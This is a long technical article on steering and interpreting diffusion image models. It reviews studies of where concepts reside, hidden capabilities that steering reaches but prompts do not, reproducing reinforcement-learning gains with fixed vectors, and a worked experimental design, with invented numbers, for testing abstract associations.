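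Experiments that remove a direction also need a control. Setting part of an activation to zero can produce a vector unlike any the later layers received in training, and the resulting damage would look like evidence that the removed part mattered. In some tests, Meng and colleagues instead replaced the removed part with random noise of the same mean and variance. The noise destroys the information but keeps the activation's statistics similar.

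### Does the concept come from the text encoder?

The text encoder may already associate glasses with faces, or kings with men, before the denoiser runs. The denoiser must still be able to draw what the encoder's vectors describe, but a successful edit with a prompt doesn't show which network the association came from.

The simplest way to exclude the text encoder is to use a model without one, such as the face model of Haas and colleagues. Its directions for pose, age and smiling must come from the denoiser itself. The depth result also suggests that the denoiser supplies information of its own, since a prompt such as "a car in the street" doesn't specify how far away each pixel is.

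For concepts that do come from a prompt, researchers can trace the path that the information takes. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did this for Stable Diffusion:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as one that names Van Gogh's style, and record the activations.
2. Add random noise to the vector for the key words and generate again. The picture no longer follows the prompt.
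3. Repeat the corrupted run, but copy in the recorded activations at a single layer.
4. Measure with CLIP whether the picture follows the prompt again.

In the text encoder, copying restored the concept only in the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject. This was true for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the U-Net, many layers had some effect, and different layers mattered for different properties.

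The experiment shows where information about the prompt passes through the model, but not that the text encoder contains the visual knowledge. It corrupts the words at the encoder's input, so a repair just after that point may succeed only because everything downstream then receives nearly correct information. The U-Net still has to turn that information into brushstrokes.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such single location in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. They therefore tested the U-Net's cross-attention layers, giving a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the artist's name and the rest the full prompt. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. In SDXL, 3 of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style and 5 to control objects. In DeepFloyd, the controlling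 layers depended on the prompt and were different for "the British Monarch" and "the President of the United States".

The earlier study found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, but it tested whether copying one layer into a corrupted run is enough to bring the style back. Changing the text given to a few layers in an intact run instead tests whether the picture needs those layers. A layer can be necessary without being sufficient, so a claim about where a concept is located should specify which one the experiment tested.

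In diffusion transformers, the boundary between text and image processing is less clear. The vectors of Konovalova and colleagues worked mainly through the text stream inside FLUX.1. That stream starts from a text encoder's word vectors, so a direction recorded there may carry a distinction that the encoder made. A vector from the image stream, tested with a prompt that doesn't mention the concept, would be better evidence about the image side of the model.

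### Directions that put the content in

Some methods find a direction by optimising for the desired picture. Asyrp, for example, adjusts its shift until CLIP classifies the image as showing a smile. With tens of thousands of numbers to adjust, the optimiser might find a combination that makes the later layers draw a smile, even if the model never uses that combination when it generates smiles without steering. The direction would then produce smiles without being the model's own representation of them.

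How serious this objection is depends on how the researcher found the direction. Chen and colleagues fitted their probes to read depth from unaltered runs, and only afterwards tested whether the same probes could guide a change. Taking the average difference between contrasting prompts doesn't use the steered pictures either. If a direction found in either of these ways works, the researcher can't have selected it for working, except through the choice of layer and strength.

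Researchers usually test an optimised direction on pictures they did not use to fit it. A vector that merely stored one face's smile should misplace the mouth on another face. The eye and mouth directions that Haas and colleagues computed from a single face also worked on other faces. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Butt, Skierś and colleagues fitted their steering method for FLUX.1 on 800 seeds and validated it on 100 others. They fitted it on one-step pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, and it also worked unchanged with four steps and in FLUX.1-dev.

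A more demanding test uses no pictures to build the vectors. Zeng and colleagues built vectors from 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", then added them while the model was producing an image. In one model, UniAR, these vectors had on average 84% of the effect of vectors built from pictures. Emotion and age transferred well, but left and right hardly transferred at all in any of the three models tested. Because the text-based vectors were built without pictures, they can't have stored the appearance of example images. However, these models use the same weights for text and images, so the result may not carry over to a diffusion model with a separate text encoder.

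Even a held-out test only partly answers the objection. A vector trained on photographs of one particular dog might place that dog in new scenes, across seeds and prompts, by combining fur, ears and colours that the model can already draw. This could happen even if the model had no concept of that dog before. The test does show that the direction relies on general abilities of the model rather than on a stored picture.

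Reading and steering together give better evidence. If a direction represents smiling, unsteered pictures of smiling people should have larger activations along it than unsteered pictures of people who aren't smiling. If they don't, the optimiser has probably found a way to produce smiles that the model doesn't normally use. This check is especially important when a direction produces something that prompts fail to produce, because there may be few unsteered pictures to compare with.

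### When a direction fails

If steering a model toward a concept fails, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because the researcher may have fitted the wrong direction. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) steered a model toward the kuvasz, a breed of dog, using directions fitted in two ways. With the average difference in activations, a classifier recognised a kuvasz in 6.2% of the pictures, most of which showed a dog standing in profile. With a direction from a more elaborate fitting method, the figure was 30.5%, and the poses were more varied. The model could clearly generate the breed, but a test with only the simpler direction would have suggested that it couldn't.

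Whether steering works can also depend on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues' anime feature, for example, worked only with a prompt for a cartoon. Failure on other prompts is evidence against a direction that works for every subject, but the model could still represent the concept in a way that later layers use only in suitable pictures.

Finally, a model may represent a concept whose stages don't lie along a straight line. Butt and colleagues prompted FLUX.1 for five stages of a property, such as hair from straight through wavy to coily, using the same starting noise each time. The activations for the middle stages were well off the line between the two ends, so no single fixed direction passed through all the stages the model represented. Moving the activations along that line left the hair nearly unchanged at first, then abruptly changed it to the final stage. A curved path fitted to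 all five stages gave smoother changes, and on FLUX.1-schnell it raised a CLIP-based score for changing the picture in the intended direction from 0.108 to 0.170.

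## Concepts that steering reaches and prompts do not

When a prompt fails to produce a concept, the model may be unable to draw it, or able to draw it but not in response to those words. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a particular situation). A bilingual person who speaks only English at work is still competent in their other language.

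Steering can reveal abilities that prompting does not. But a vector fitted to pictures of the desired result might also supply something the model lacked. A success is therefore evidence that the model had already learned the concept, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the researchers fitted and what data they used.

### A missing combination of colour and size

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small U-Net models on 32 × 32 pixel pictures, each showing one circle. The training data had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue ones. To draw one, a model has to combine a size and a colour that never appeared together in training.

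These models take numbers instead of text. The prompt is a size and a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue. An embedding network turns the prompt into a vector $h$, which the denoiser receives. Park and colleagues saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during five training runs, and tried to get a small blue circle from each checkpoint in three ways:

- **Ordinary prompting** uses the size and colour values of a small blue circle.
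- **Overprompting** exaggerates the colour. If blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in training, the prompt might ask for (0.25, 0.25, 0.75). Park and colleagues tried five colours, from the ordinary blue to an almost pure one, and reported the best result.
- **Internal intervention** leaves the prompt alone and changes $h$:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,h_{\text{blue}}-\beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Here $h_{\text{blue}}$ is the part of $h$ that points along the model's own vector for a strong blue, and $h_{\text{large}}$ is the same for a large size. They tried 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using four values of each.

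A separate classifier judged the colour and size of each circle. With overprompting or internal intervention, all five runs produced small blue circles from about training step 6,000 onward. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others failed.

Before about 6,000 steps, none of the three ways worked. The models produced something close to one of the combinations they were trained on, either a small red circle or a large blue one, depending on which property differed more strongly in the training pictures. The same search over 16 settings failed at these earlier checkpoints, which suggests that the later successes did not come merely from trying many settings and keeping the best. Classifier-free guidance also began to help only after about 6,000 steps.

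To find out what delayed ordinary prompting, Park and colleagues put the embedding network from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. In some of the five runs, ordinary prompts then worked about as early as the interventions did. In those runs, the denoiser could already draw small blue circles, but the embedding network didn't yet translate the prompt into the vector the denoiser needed. The swap didn't help in the other runs, so this explanation is incomplete.

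Something similar may happen in Stable Diffusion. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) found that when a prompt describes several objects, the model often gives a colour or texture to the wrong one. Text embeddings that produce the correct picture exist, but CLIP, the model's text encoder, doesn't output them. Training a single linear layer on top of CLIP with a small set of pictures and captions clearly improved the results.

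Overprompting, which uses an unusual prompt, reached the concept, so the claim that prompts can't reach it holds only for the ordinary prompt. Park and colleagues also show examples from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which overprompting helps.

Incomplete labels widen the gap between steering and prompting. Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, removed the word "red" from half of the triangles' labels, and then asked for a blue triangle. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. As they removed the word from more labels, the generated triangles turned from blue to purple and finally to red. They compare this with a large text-to-image model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Captions seldom mention that a strawberry is red, so the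 model learns the colour as part of what "strawberry" means.

Park and colleagues also trained a model on CelebA photographs of men with and without hats and of women without hats. Ordinary prompts didn't produce women with hats within 2 million training steps, but interventions inside the model began to produce them after about 500,000.

"Emergence of Hidden Capabilities" ends with the hypothesis that generative models acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, and that ordinary prompts may not bring them out. The paper's definition of a capability counts any method of producing the new combination, so the hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it sounds. An intervention that carried a detailed description of a small blue circle would qualify, even if the model had learned nothing about combining size and colour. The paper's own interventions avoid this problem because they adjust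 only one or two numbers, and their directions come from the model's vectors for blue and large, without any pictures of small blue circles.

The suddenness has some theoretical support. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) analyses a simpler learning problem mathematically and finds that it reproduces key features of how diffusion models learn to combine concepts. The analysis predicts that the test error can rise and fall early in training. An experiment with a text-conditioned diffusion model confirmed the analysis's new predictions.

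### How training data affects reachability

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) studies which flaws in the training data make a concept unreachable. It defines reachability as the share of generated images that contain the target combination of concepts under a given method, such as prompting or steering. A concept can therefore be much more reachable by steering than by prompting in the same model.

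Their pictures show two shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other. Each shape is one of three kinds and one of three colours, and the two always differ in colour, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. The full dataset has 1,000 pictures of each combination, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". For every version of the dataset, they trained four small models from different seeds. They generated 100 pictures per test and used classifiers to check both shapes and both colours. The classifiers were 96.6% accurate on generated pictures that people had labelled.

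To steer, they fit a vector $v$ to pictures of the target combination while the model's weights stay fixed. For steering in the text embedding, training minimises

$$L(v)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,e+v)\big\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is a target picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $e$ is the embedding of a starting prompt. This is the usual training objective for a diffusion model, but only $v$ changes. They also fit vectors that they add at the bottleneck.

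| Training data | Ordinary prompting | Steering the text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 combinations, equally common | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Only the target combination missing | High | Similar |
| No square in front in any picture | Fails | Above 50% |
| Back shapes are blue if and only if they are circles | Fails to separate the two | Moderately high |
| Captions name fewer than two of the four factors | Below 30% | Below 30% |

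Leaving out a single combination had little effect, since the training pictures still showed each of its parts in the right position. To make the task harder, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues gradually replaced the pictures that contained one concept, such as a square in front, with pictures that did not. Reachability fell slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the pictures (roughly 540 of 54,000), then dropped sharply. The threshold was similar for colours and shapes.

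When the training data contained no squares in front, prompts for "a red triangle behind a green square" failed, but steering the text embedding succeeded more than half the time. The training data did include squares at the back, with at least 59% of each square visible. The result suggests that the models could use what they had learned from these squares to draw a complete square in front. But the steering vector was fitted using pictures with squares in front, which the models were not trained on. For some other concepts that were missing from a position in the training data, steering succeeded at only moderate or very low rates.

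In the caption experiment, the models did see every combination, but the captions left out some factors, for example by naming only the front shape. When the captions named fewer than two factors, average reachability fell below 30% for every method. The models produced the named factors correctly, but the omitted ones were close to random with prompting and only somewhat better with steering.

These models could draw the missing colours and shapes, since they produced them at random, but they had no way to select them. Steering usually failed in this experiment, even though it again had pictures of the target to learn from. An optimised vector therefore can't make a model produce just any result. It seems to depend on something already in the model, and in these tests informative captions did more to put it there than pictures alone.

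Bottleneck steering was weaker overall than steering the text embedding. It worked best when the starting prompt already described the target, and got worse as more of the four factors had to change. Targets that required a vector of greater magnitude were generally harder to reach. The bottleneck vectors had 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192 numbers, compared with 10 × 512 = 5,120 for the text embedding. If steering worked simply by storing a description of the target in the vector, the bottleneck vectors should have had an advantage.

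#### Checks on photographs and Stable Diffusion

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the tests on 16,000 CelebA photographs, each labelled as a man or a woman with or without a hat. Reachability again fell sharply when hats appeared in less than about 1% of the photographs. When the captions omitted one of the two factors, about 50% of the images were correct, and when they omitted both, about 25% were, as expected from guessing. For several of these tests, the paper plots only the better of the two steering methods, which slightly favours steering over prompting.

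They then steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with vectors fitted to 200 pictures per concept, and compared 50 pairs of images from matching seeds. The results were mixed:

- **A beaker.** Steering turned many unrelated images into recognisable beakers, with measurement marks and liquid inside. It changed little where the prompt had already worked.
- **A person walking left.** Steering often had no effect and sometimes turned the person to the right, although all 200 pictures showed people walking left. The phrase "walking left" appears in only 431 of the model's English training captions, compared with about 3.45 million for "walking".
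- **A rainbow in black and white.** Some images showed a grey arc, while others lost the rainbow, kept its colours or turned into something like woodgrain.

The paper gives no success rates for these three concepts. The failure with "walking left" fits the caption experiment, because photographs of people walking left are common but captions rarely mention the direction.

### Reproducing reinforcement learning with fixed vectors

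Both of these studies looked for particular missing concepts, while Meral and colleagues asked a similar question about general skills that large models gain from reinforcement learning. In this training, a model generates images, an automatic scorer rates them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. This can greatly improve how well a model draws the text a prompt asks for or places several objects in a scene.

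These skills depend on the prompt, so the training might add calculations that respond differently to each one. Meral and colleagues tested whether a constant shift could produce the same skills. They froze the original model and added vectors to the outputs of its transformer blocks. The vectors were the same for every prompt, seed, word and image patch, and differed only between blocks, between the text and image streams, between the prompted and unprompted runs, and between the early and late steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the adapter trained with reinforcement learning.

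#### Velocity matching

The researchers fit the vectors as follows:

1. Generate a picture with the tuned model and add noise to it.
2. Have both models predict the velocity from the same noisy picture and prompt.
3. Adjust the vectors in the original model to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions.
4. Repeat with other prompts and noise levels.

Meral and colleagues do not use the scorer in the fitting. They evaluate the vectors on prompts not used for fitting, dividing the gain in score from adding the vectors by the gain from reinforcement learning.

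They compared this with simple averaging, which subtracts the original model's activations from the tuned model's and averages the differences over prompts, positions and steps.

| Model | What the scorer rewards | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct lettering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
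| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with no penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gains. Averaging failed for different reasons on different tasks. For PickScore on Stable Diffusion, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For lettering, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the fitted vectors' component along the averaged ones, 96% of the gain remained.

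Averaging captures how the activations typically change, including changes that hardly affect the picture, and loses changes that differ between prompts. Velocity matching instead searches for any constant shift that has the right effect on the output. This shift isn't unique. Two fits for lettering with different starting values achieved almost the same gain, although their vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. The vectors can therefore improve the model's lettering, but they don't identify a single direction that represents lettering inside the model.

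Human ratings showed the improvement as well as the scorers' results. In a comparison with 25 raters, images from the steered models won 60% to 65% of the time against the original model's, and 50% to 52% against the tuned model's. The vectors also reproduced side effects of the PickScore training. Colours varied only 0.55 times as much in the tuned model's images as in the original's, and 0.54 times as much with the vectors.

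#### How a constant shift can depend on the prompt

A vector that is the same for every prompt can't contain the words that a particular prompt asks for. To find where the prompt-specific part comes from, Meral and colleagues ran the steered model but gave the image patches in its attention layers the text information from the unsteered model for the same noisy picture. Only 20.5% of the lettering gain and 10.5% of the PickScore gain remained. The same replacement in the tuned models left 26.4% and 24.5% of these gains. When they instead replaced the information that the words receive from the image patches, at least 84% of each gain remained. Both kinds of training therefore improve the picture mainly by changing the information that the image patches receive from the prompt.

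The attention formula shows how one shift can affect patches differently. Each patch has a query vector $q$, which the layer compares with a key vector for every word. Let $m$ be the share of the patch's attention that goes to the words, and suppose the same vector $\delta$ is added to every word's key. The new share $m'$ satisfies

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\;e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. Suppose two patches each give the words 20% of their attention. If the last factor is 2 for one patch and 1/2 for the other, their shares become 33% and 11%. In the actual model, normalisation layers make the shift in the keys vary from word to word, so the formula describes a simplified case.

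This is good evidence that the frozen model handles what is specific to each prompt. Even without the vectors, on composition prompts it had failed with three seeds, it succeeded with a fourth 14.9% of the time. On these same prompts, the vectors recovered 97.7% of the tuned model's gain. Adding "with clear, legible text" to the prompt raised the lettering score by only 0.011, compared with 0.324 for the vectors. But Meral and colleagues tested only this wording, so a better prompt may exist.

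### Did the model already have the ability?

Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute. Their control experiments show why the recovery rates alone can't establish this.

Researchers invented six people and used the existing method DreamBooth to teach FLUX.1-dev each face from ten artificial portraits. The original model couldn't have learned these faces. Even so, fixed vectors fitted to the retrained models recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in facial similarity. The vectors reproduced each person's general appearance but often missed the details that make a face recognisable. An adapter with as many parameters as the vectors, but whose output depended on its input, recovered 81% to 91%. For the image models tuned with reinforcement learning, such an adapter had no detectable advantage over the vectors.

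The two cases therefore differ in degree. A constant shift can reproduce much of a new face, perhaps because the model can already draw its features, such as a broad nose or curly hair. Constant shifts can also partly imitate random changes to the weights. Fitted shifts reduced the error in imitating the reinforcement-learning changes by 87% for PickScore and 69% for lettering. For random changes of comparable effect, they reduced it by 44% and 33%. Part of any recovery rate thus reflects how well constant shifts imitate small changes in general. The direction of the shift also matters, since random shifts as large as the fitted ones lowered the PickScore result by 4.7 points.

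#### Counting the information

Researchers who study language models have tried to make the difference between old and new abilities measurable. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one, and point out that the two can look the same if we only watch the model's behaviour before training. They propose measuring how many bits of useful information the model takes from the training examples:

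$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on the $i$th answer just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the fully trained model's average error on new examples, both in bits. Suppose a model's error starts at 2 bits and ends at 0.1 over 100 examples. If the error drops to 0.1 after the first example, the EDL is 1.9 bits. If it falls evenly over all 100, the EDL is about 95 bits.

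*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of language models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough to elicit the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters eliminated up to half of the performance gap between the original and the fully retrained model, and training thousands to tens of thousands eliminated 95% of it.

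None of the three image studies reports an EDL, but we can estimate the maximum amount of information their vectors could hold. A result from language models suggests that this can be a lot. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised one input vector until a frozen language model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book with at least 99% accuracy, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which the model couldn't have predicted from its knowledge of language.

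In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, a vector of 2,048 numbers carried about 2,265 bits of information about random words, or 1.1 bits per number. The table applies this rate to the image studies as a rough guide, since an image model may use more or less information from each number.

| Steering method | What the researchers adjusted | Rough capacity | Fitted to examples of the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
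| Park and colleagues, overprompting | A choice of 5 colours | 2.3 bits | No |
| Park and colleagues, internal intervention | A choice of 16 pairs of strengths | 4 bits | No |
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, text embedding | 5,120 numbers | 5,600 bits | Yes |
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, bottleneck | 8,192 numbers | 9,000 bits | Yes |
| Meral and colleagues | 288,768 numbers | 320,000 bits | Yes, to the tuned model's images and predictions |

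Four bits can't describe how to draw a small blue circle, so Park and colleagues have the best case that the ability was already in the model. The vectors of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues can hold far more information than the under 6 bits needed to name one of 54 combinations. They might even hold enough to describe what a square in front looks like, so optimising them may have added that content rather than drawn on what the model had learned. The failures with uninformative captions and the weaker results at the bottleneck are evidence against this possibility, but they don't rule it out.

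The vectors of Meral and colleagues could store the most information, though they may not use much of that capacity. As few as 64 training prompts were enough to fit the lettering vectors, and a restricted set of 35,328 numbers still recovered 89.5% of the lettering gain. The words to be drawn in the test images were different from those in training, so the vectors can't have stored the test words. They could still have added a general improvement that the original model lacked, such as cleaner letter shapes.

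#### Would a better prompt work?

Even if the model already had the ability, there may be no prompt that brings it out. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering a language model almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each gives one exact set of activations, so adding a vector to one set almost never gives another. The proof covers both random vectors and the common kind made by averaging differences between prompts. A vector designed to match another prompt's activations at one token almost surely fails to match them at the next.

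Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model into a behaviour doesn't show that users could get the same behaviour by prompting. This matters for safety tests because someone who can download a model can also change its activations, while users of a closed service can only send prompts. However, Mishra and colleagues' proof covers only exact matches between prompted and steered activations. It doesn't show that prompting must fail, because a prompt whose activations are merely close to the steered ones might give the same result. In Park and colleagues' models, where the prompt is a set of numbers that can vary continuously, overprompting produced an input that worked.

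### What toy data can show about large models

Researchers who train a model on artificial pictures can know exactly what it has seen. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could be certain that no training picture had a square in front, and Park and colleagues could check the same request at every stage of training. This is hard to do with Stable Diffusion, whose training data includes billions of pictures with unreliable captions. The toy experiments therefore give firm evidence that a model can sometimes draw a concept even when a prompt for it fails. They also let researchers separate causes of failed prompts that usually occur together, such as rare concepts and vague captions.

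The 1% threshold from the toy models doesn't seem to apply to Stable Diffusion. The word "beaker" appears in about 52,000 captions in a collection of roughly two billion, or less than 0.003%, yet the model drew some beakers from an ordinary prompt. The absolute number of examples may matter more than their share, or learning about other glassware may help. The toy models had little else to learn from, with only three shapes and three colours.

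Toy concepts are also unusually easy to separate. A circle's colour and size can vary independently, so it is obvious what a small blue circle should look like. It is less clear what a black-and-white rainbow should look like, because colour is part of what makes a rainbow recognisable. When steering produces a grey arc or a woodgrain pattern, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the concept, the vector fails to capture it, or the request has no single correct picture.

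## What steering shows about abstract concepts and learned associations

An abstract phrase such as "carbon emissions", like a black-and-white rainbow, has no single correct picture. A researcher who steers towards the phrase therefore can't check whether the result is right, and has to infer from it what the model associates with the words.

### The car pictures

In *The Stable Artist*, Brack and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "a picture of a car" and steered the image towards "carbon emissions". The car looked much older, and they presume that it would pollute more. Steering away from "safety" produced a convertible with no roof and, they suggest, more horsepower. They call both results logically sound and take them as a sign of "understanding" (their quotation marks) that goes beyond image captions.

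The evidence for this is one picture for each push, both made from the same starting noise in the same model. Brack and colleagues chose them for a figure that also shows ordinary edits. They don't report how often the same thing happens with other seeds, what an unrelated phrase does to the same car, or what people who didn't know the phrase saw in the pictures. *SEGA*, the later paper on the method, moves the car pictures to an appendix and claims only, in the caption, that such guidance "may reveal" how the model represents a concept.

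It is also unclear what would have counted as a failure. An old car is a sensible result for "carbon emissions", but so are exhaust smoke, a traffic jam, a bigger car, a dirty car and a factory in the background. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong push produces each of these six outcomes by accident 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least one would then appear in $1-0.9^6\approx 47\%$ of the pictures. A sensible result is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher wrote down the expected result beforehand.

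### Other explanations for the old car

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model learned which pictures tend to accompany the phrase. Photographs in articles about emissions probably often show exhaust pipes, heavy traffic and old cars. A model trained on such pictures and their captions could connect "carbon emissions" with old cars without representing any link between burning fuel and pollution.

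This could explain the convertible too. Pushing away from "safety" makes the picture less like those that accompany the word. Advertisements often mention safety for family cars but seldom for sports cars, so the result may be a sports car even if the model has no scale that runs from safe to dangerous. One way to check is to push towards "danger". If the model had such a scale, this should also give a convertible or something similar, whereas a learned association might give flames or warning signs.

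In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems at first to count against this explanation. They traced how image recognition networks get from an icon to an abstract word, for example from a burning face to "angry". They found internal features that respond to concrete things such as fire and contribute to the score for the abstract word. When they added strong noise to the paths that carried half of the total contribution, the predicted probability of the correct word fell about sevenfold. But a concrete feature's importance was almost unrelated to how strongly its name was associated with the abstract word in the training captions (the average correlation was about 0.07).

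However, that comparison relates words only to other words. A caption about emissions may not mention that the car in the photograph is old, but a model could still learn the connection between emissions and old cars from many such photographs. Ding and colleagues also studied networks that recognise simple icons, including the image half of CLIP, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the text half. Their result suggests that counting shared captions is a poor way to predict a model's associations, but those associations could still come entirely from the training data.

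Alternatively, the connection may lie in the text encoder. If CLIP gives "carbon emissions" a vector similar to the one for "old car", the pictures are evidence about CLIP rather than the denoiser.

Finally, the viewer may be making the connection, because the picture shows an old car and the viewer knows that old cars tend to pollute more. Nobody can see emissions or horsepower in a picture of a parked car. If the push had been towards "nostalgia", the same picture would have looked like an equally good result.

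### A worked test

A better experiment would compare several pushes on several subjects. All the numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

The researcher chooses 50 seeds in advance and three subjects. A car is the original case. A brand-new lorry is new but burns a lot of fuel, and a vintage bicycle is old but burns none, so these two separate emissions from age. Each subject gets an unsteered picture and four steered ones from every seed:

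- **"Carbon emissions"** is the phrase under test.
- **"Old"** shows what a push towards age does.
- **"Smoke"** shows what a push towards visible pollution does.
- **"Interest rates"** is an unrelated phrase that also comes from the news, so it controls for the general look of news photographs.

This gives 3 × 5 × 50 = 750 pictures. The four pushes use the same threshold and warm-up. Some phrases change the noise estimate more than others, so the program scales the pushes to the same length. Three raters see each picture, in random order and without knowing the phrase. They estimate the vehicle's age in years and say whether smoke is visible.

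The table shows invented results. For age, it gives the average change from the unsteered picture with the same seed. For smoke, it gives the number of pictures out of 50 that contain smoke.

| Push towards | Car: age | Car: smoke | New lorry: age | New lorry: smoke | Vintage bicycle: age | Vintage bicycle: smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Carbon emissions" | +14 | 20 | +2 | 31 | +1 | 4 |
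| "Old" | +30 | 2 | +22 | 3 | +9 | 0 |
| "Smoke" | +3 | 46 | +2 | 47 | +1 | 44 |
| "Interest rates" | +5 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the car looks 14 years older with "carbon emissions", but 5 years older even with "interest rates", so only the difference of 9 years is specific to "carbon emissions". If this difference has a standard deviation of 18 years from seed to seed, its standard error is $18/\sqrt{50}\approx 2.5$ years, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 14 years. The original observation would therefore still be supported, but with an effect of about 9 years instead of the 14 seen in the pictures.

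The other two subjects help to explain it, because they show that the direction's effect depends on whether the vehicle has an engine. The direction hardly ages the lorry, although "old" can make it look 22 years older, and rarely adds smoke to the bicycle, although "smoke" does so in 44 of the 50 pictures. It is therefore not just a weaker version of "old" or "smoke".

Other results would point elsewhere:

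| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| "Interest rates" ages the car as much as "carbon emissions" does | Any push of this size has the effect |
| The lorry and the bicycle both look older, with little smoke | The phrase brings in the old vehicles that accompany it in training |
| Smoke appears around the lorry and the bicycle alike | The phrase brings in the smoke that accompanies it in training |
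| The lorry smokes but stays new, and the bicycle doesn't change | The model connects emissions with engines |

The last result would be the most interesting, but the model could also produce it because its training pictures show many smoking lorries and few smoking bicycles. To test for more than this, the researcher would have to use subjects that rarely appear with the phrase, such as a gas pottery kiln and an electric one. If the result held, it would show that the association extends to new cases, which is closer to what people mean by understanding.

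Another check is to steer an image of a bicycle away from "carbon emissions". A bicycle emits no carbon, so if it starts to look newer, the direction also encodes age.

A researcher can use a separate group of raters to measure how much of the apparent meaning comes from the viewer. The raters see the unsteered and the steered image of the car side by side and choose which of the four phrases caused the change. Guessing would give an average of 12.5 correct answers out of 50, and would rarely give 19 or more. The researcher then tells half of a new group the true phrase and the other half a false one, and asks whether the change makes sense. If 80% of those given the true phrase say it does, and 75% of those given a false one say the same, most of the apparent meaning comes from the viewers.

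The researcher could test whether the connection comes from the text encoder or the denoiser by training two small image models with the same frozen text encoder, one of them without any captions about emissions. If both models still generate an old car, the connection doesn't depend on those captions, and the text encoder is the most likely source. If only the model trained with those captions does, its denoiser learned the connection from them.

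### Abstract words as ordinary prompts

No one seems to have steered an image model towards a large set of abstract words and rated the results in this way. The benchmark *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with ordinary prompts. It asked six image models to express 150 abstract Chinese words, 25 from each of six categories. Each prompt gave only the word and asked for an image without text. Each model made three images per word, which gave 2,700 images across the six models.

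The benchmark sets its criteria before anyone sees the images. Wang and colleagues started from dictionary definitions and wrote questions about what an image of each word would have to show. For "loyalty", one question is whether one party gives another sustained support, as opposed to merely standing nearby. An AI model answers each question $q$ with a rating $r_q$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the image's score is the average weighted by the importance $w_q$ of each question:

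$$S=\frac{\sum_q w_q\,r_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

An image passes if it scores at least 0.6. In a made-up example with weights of 3, 2 and 1 and ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 4/6 ≈ 0.67, so the image passes.

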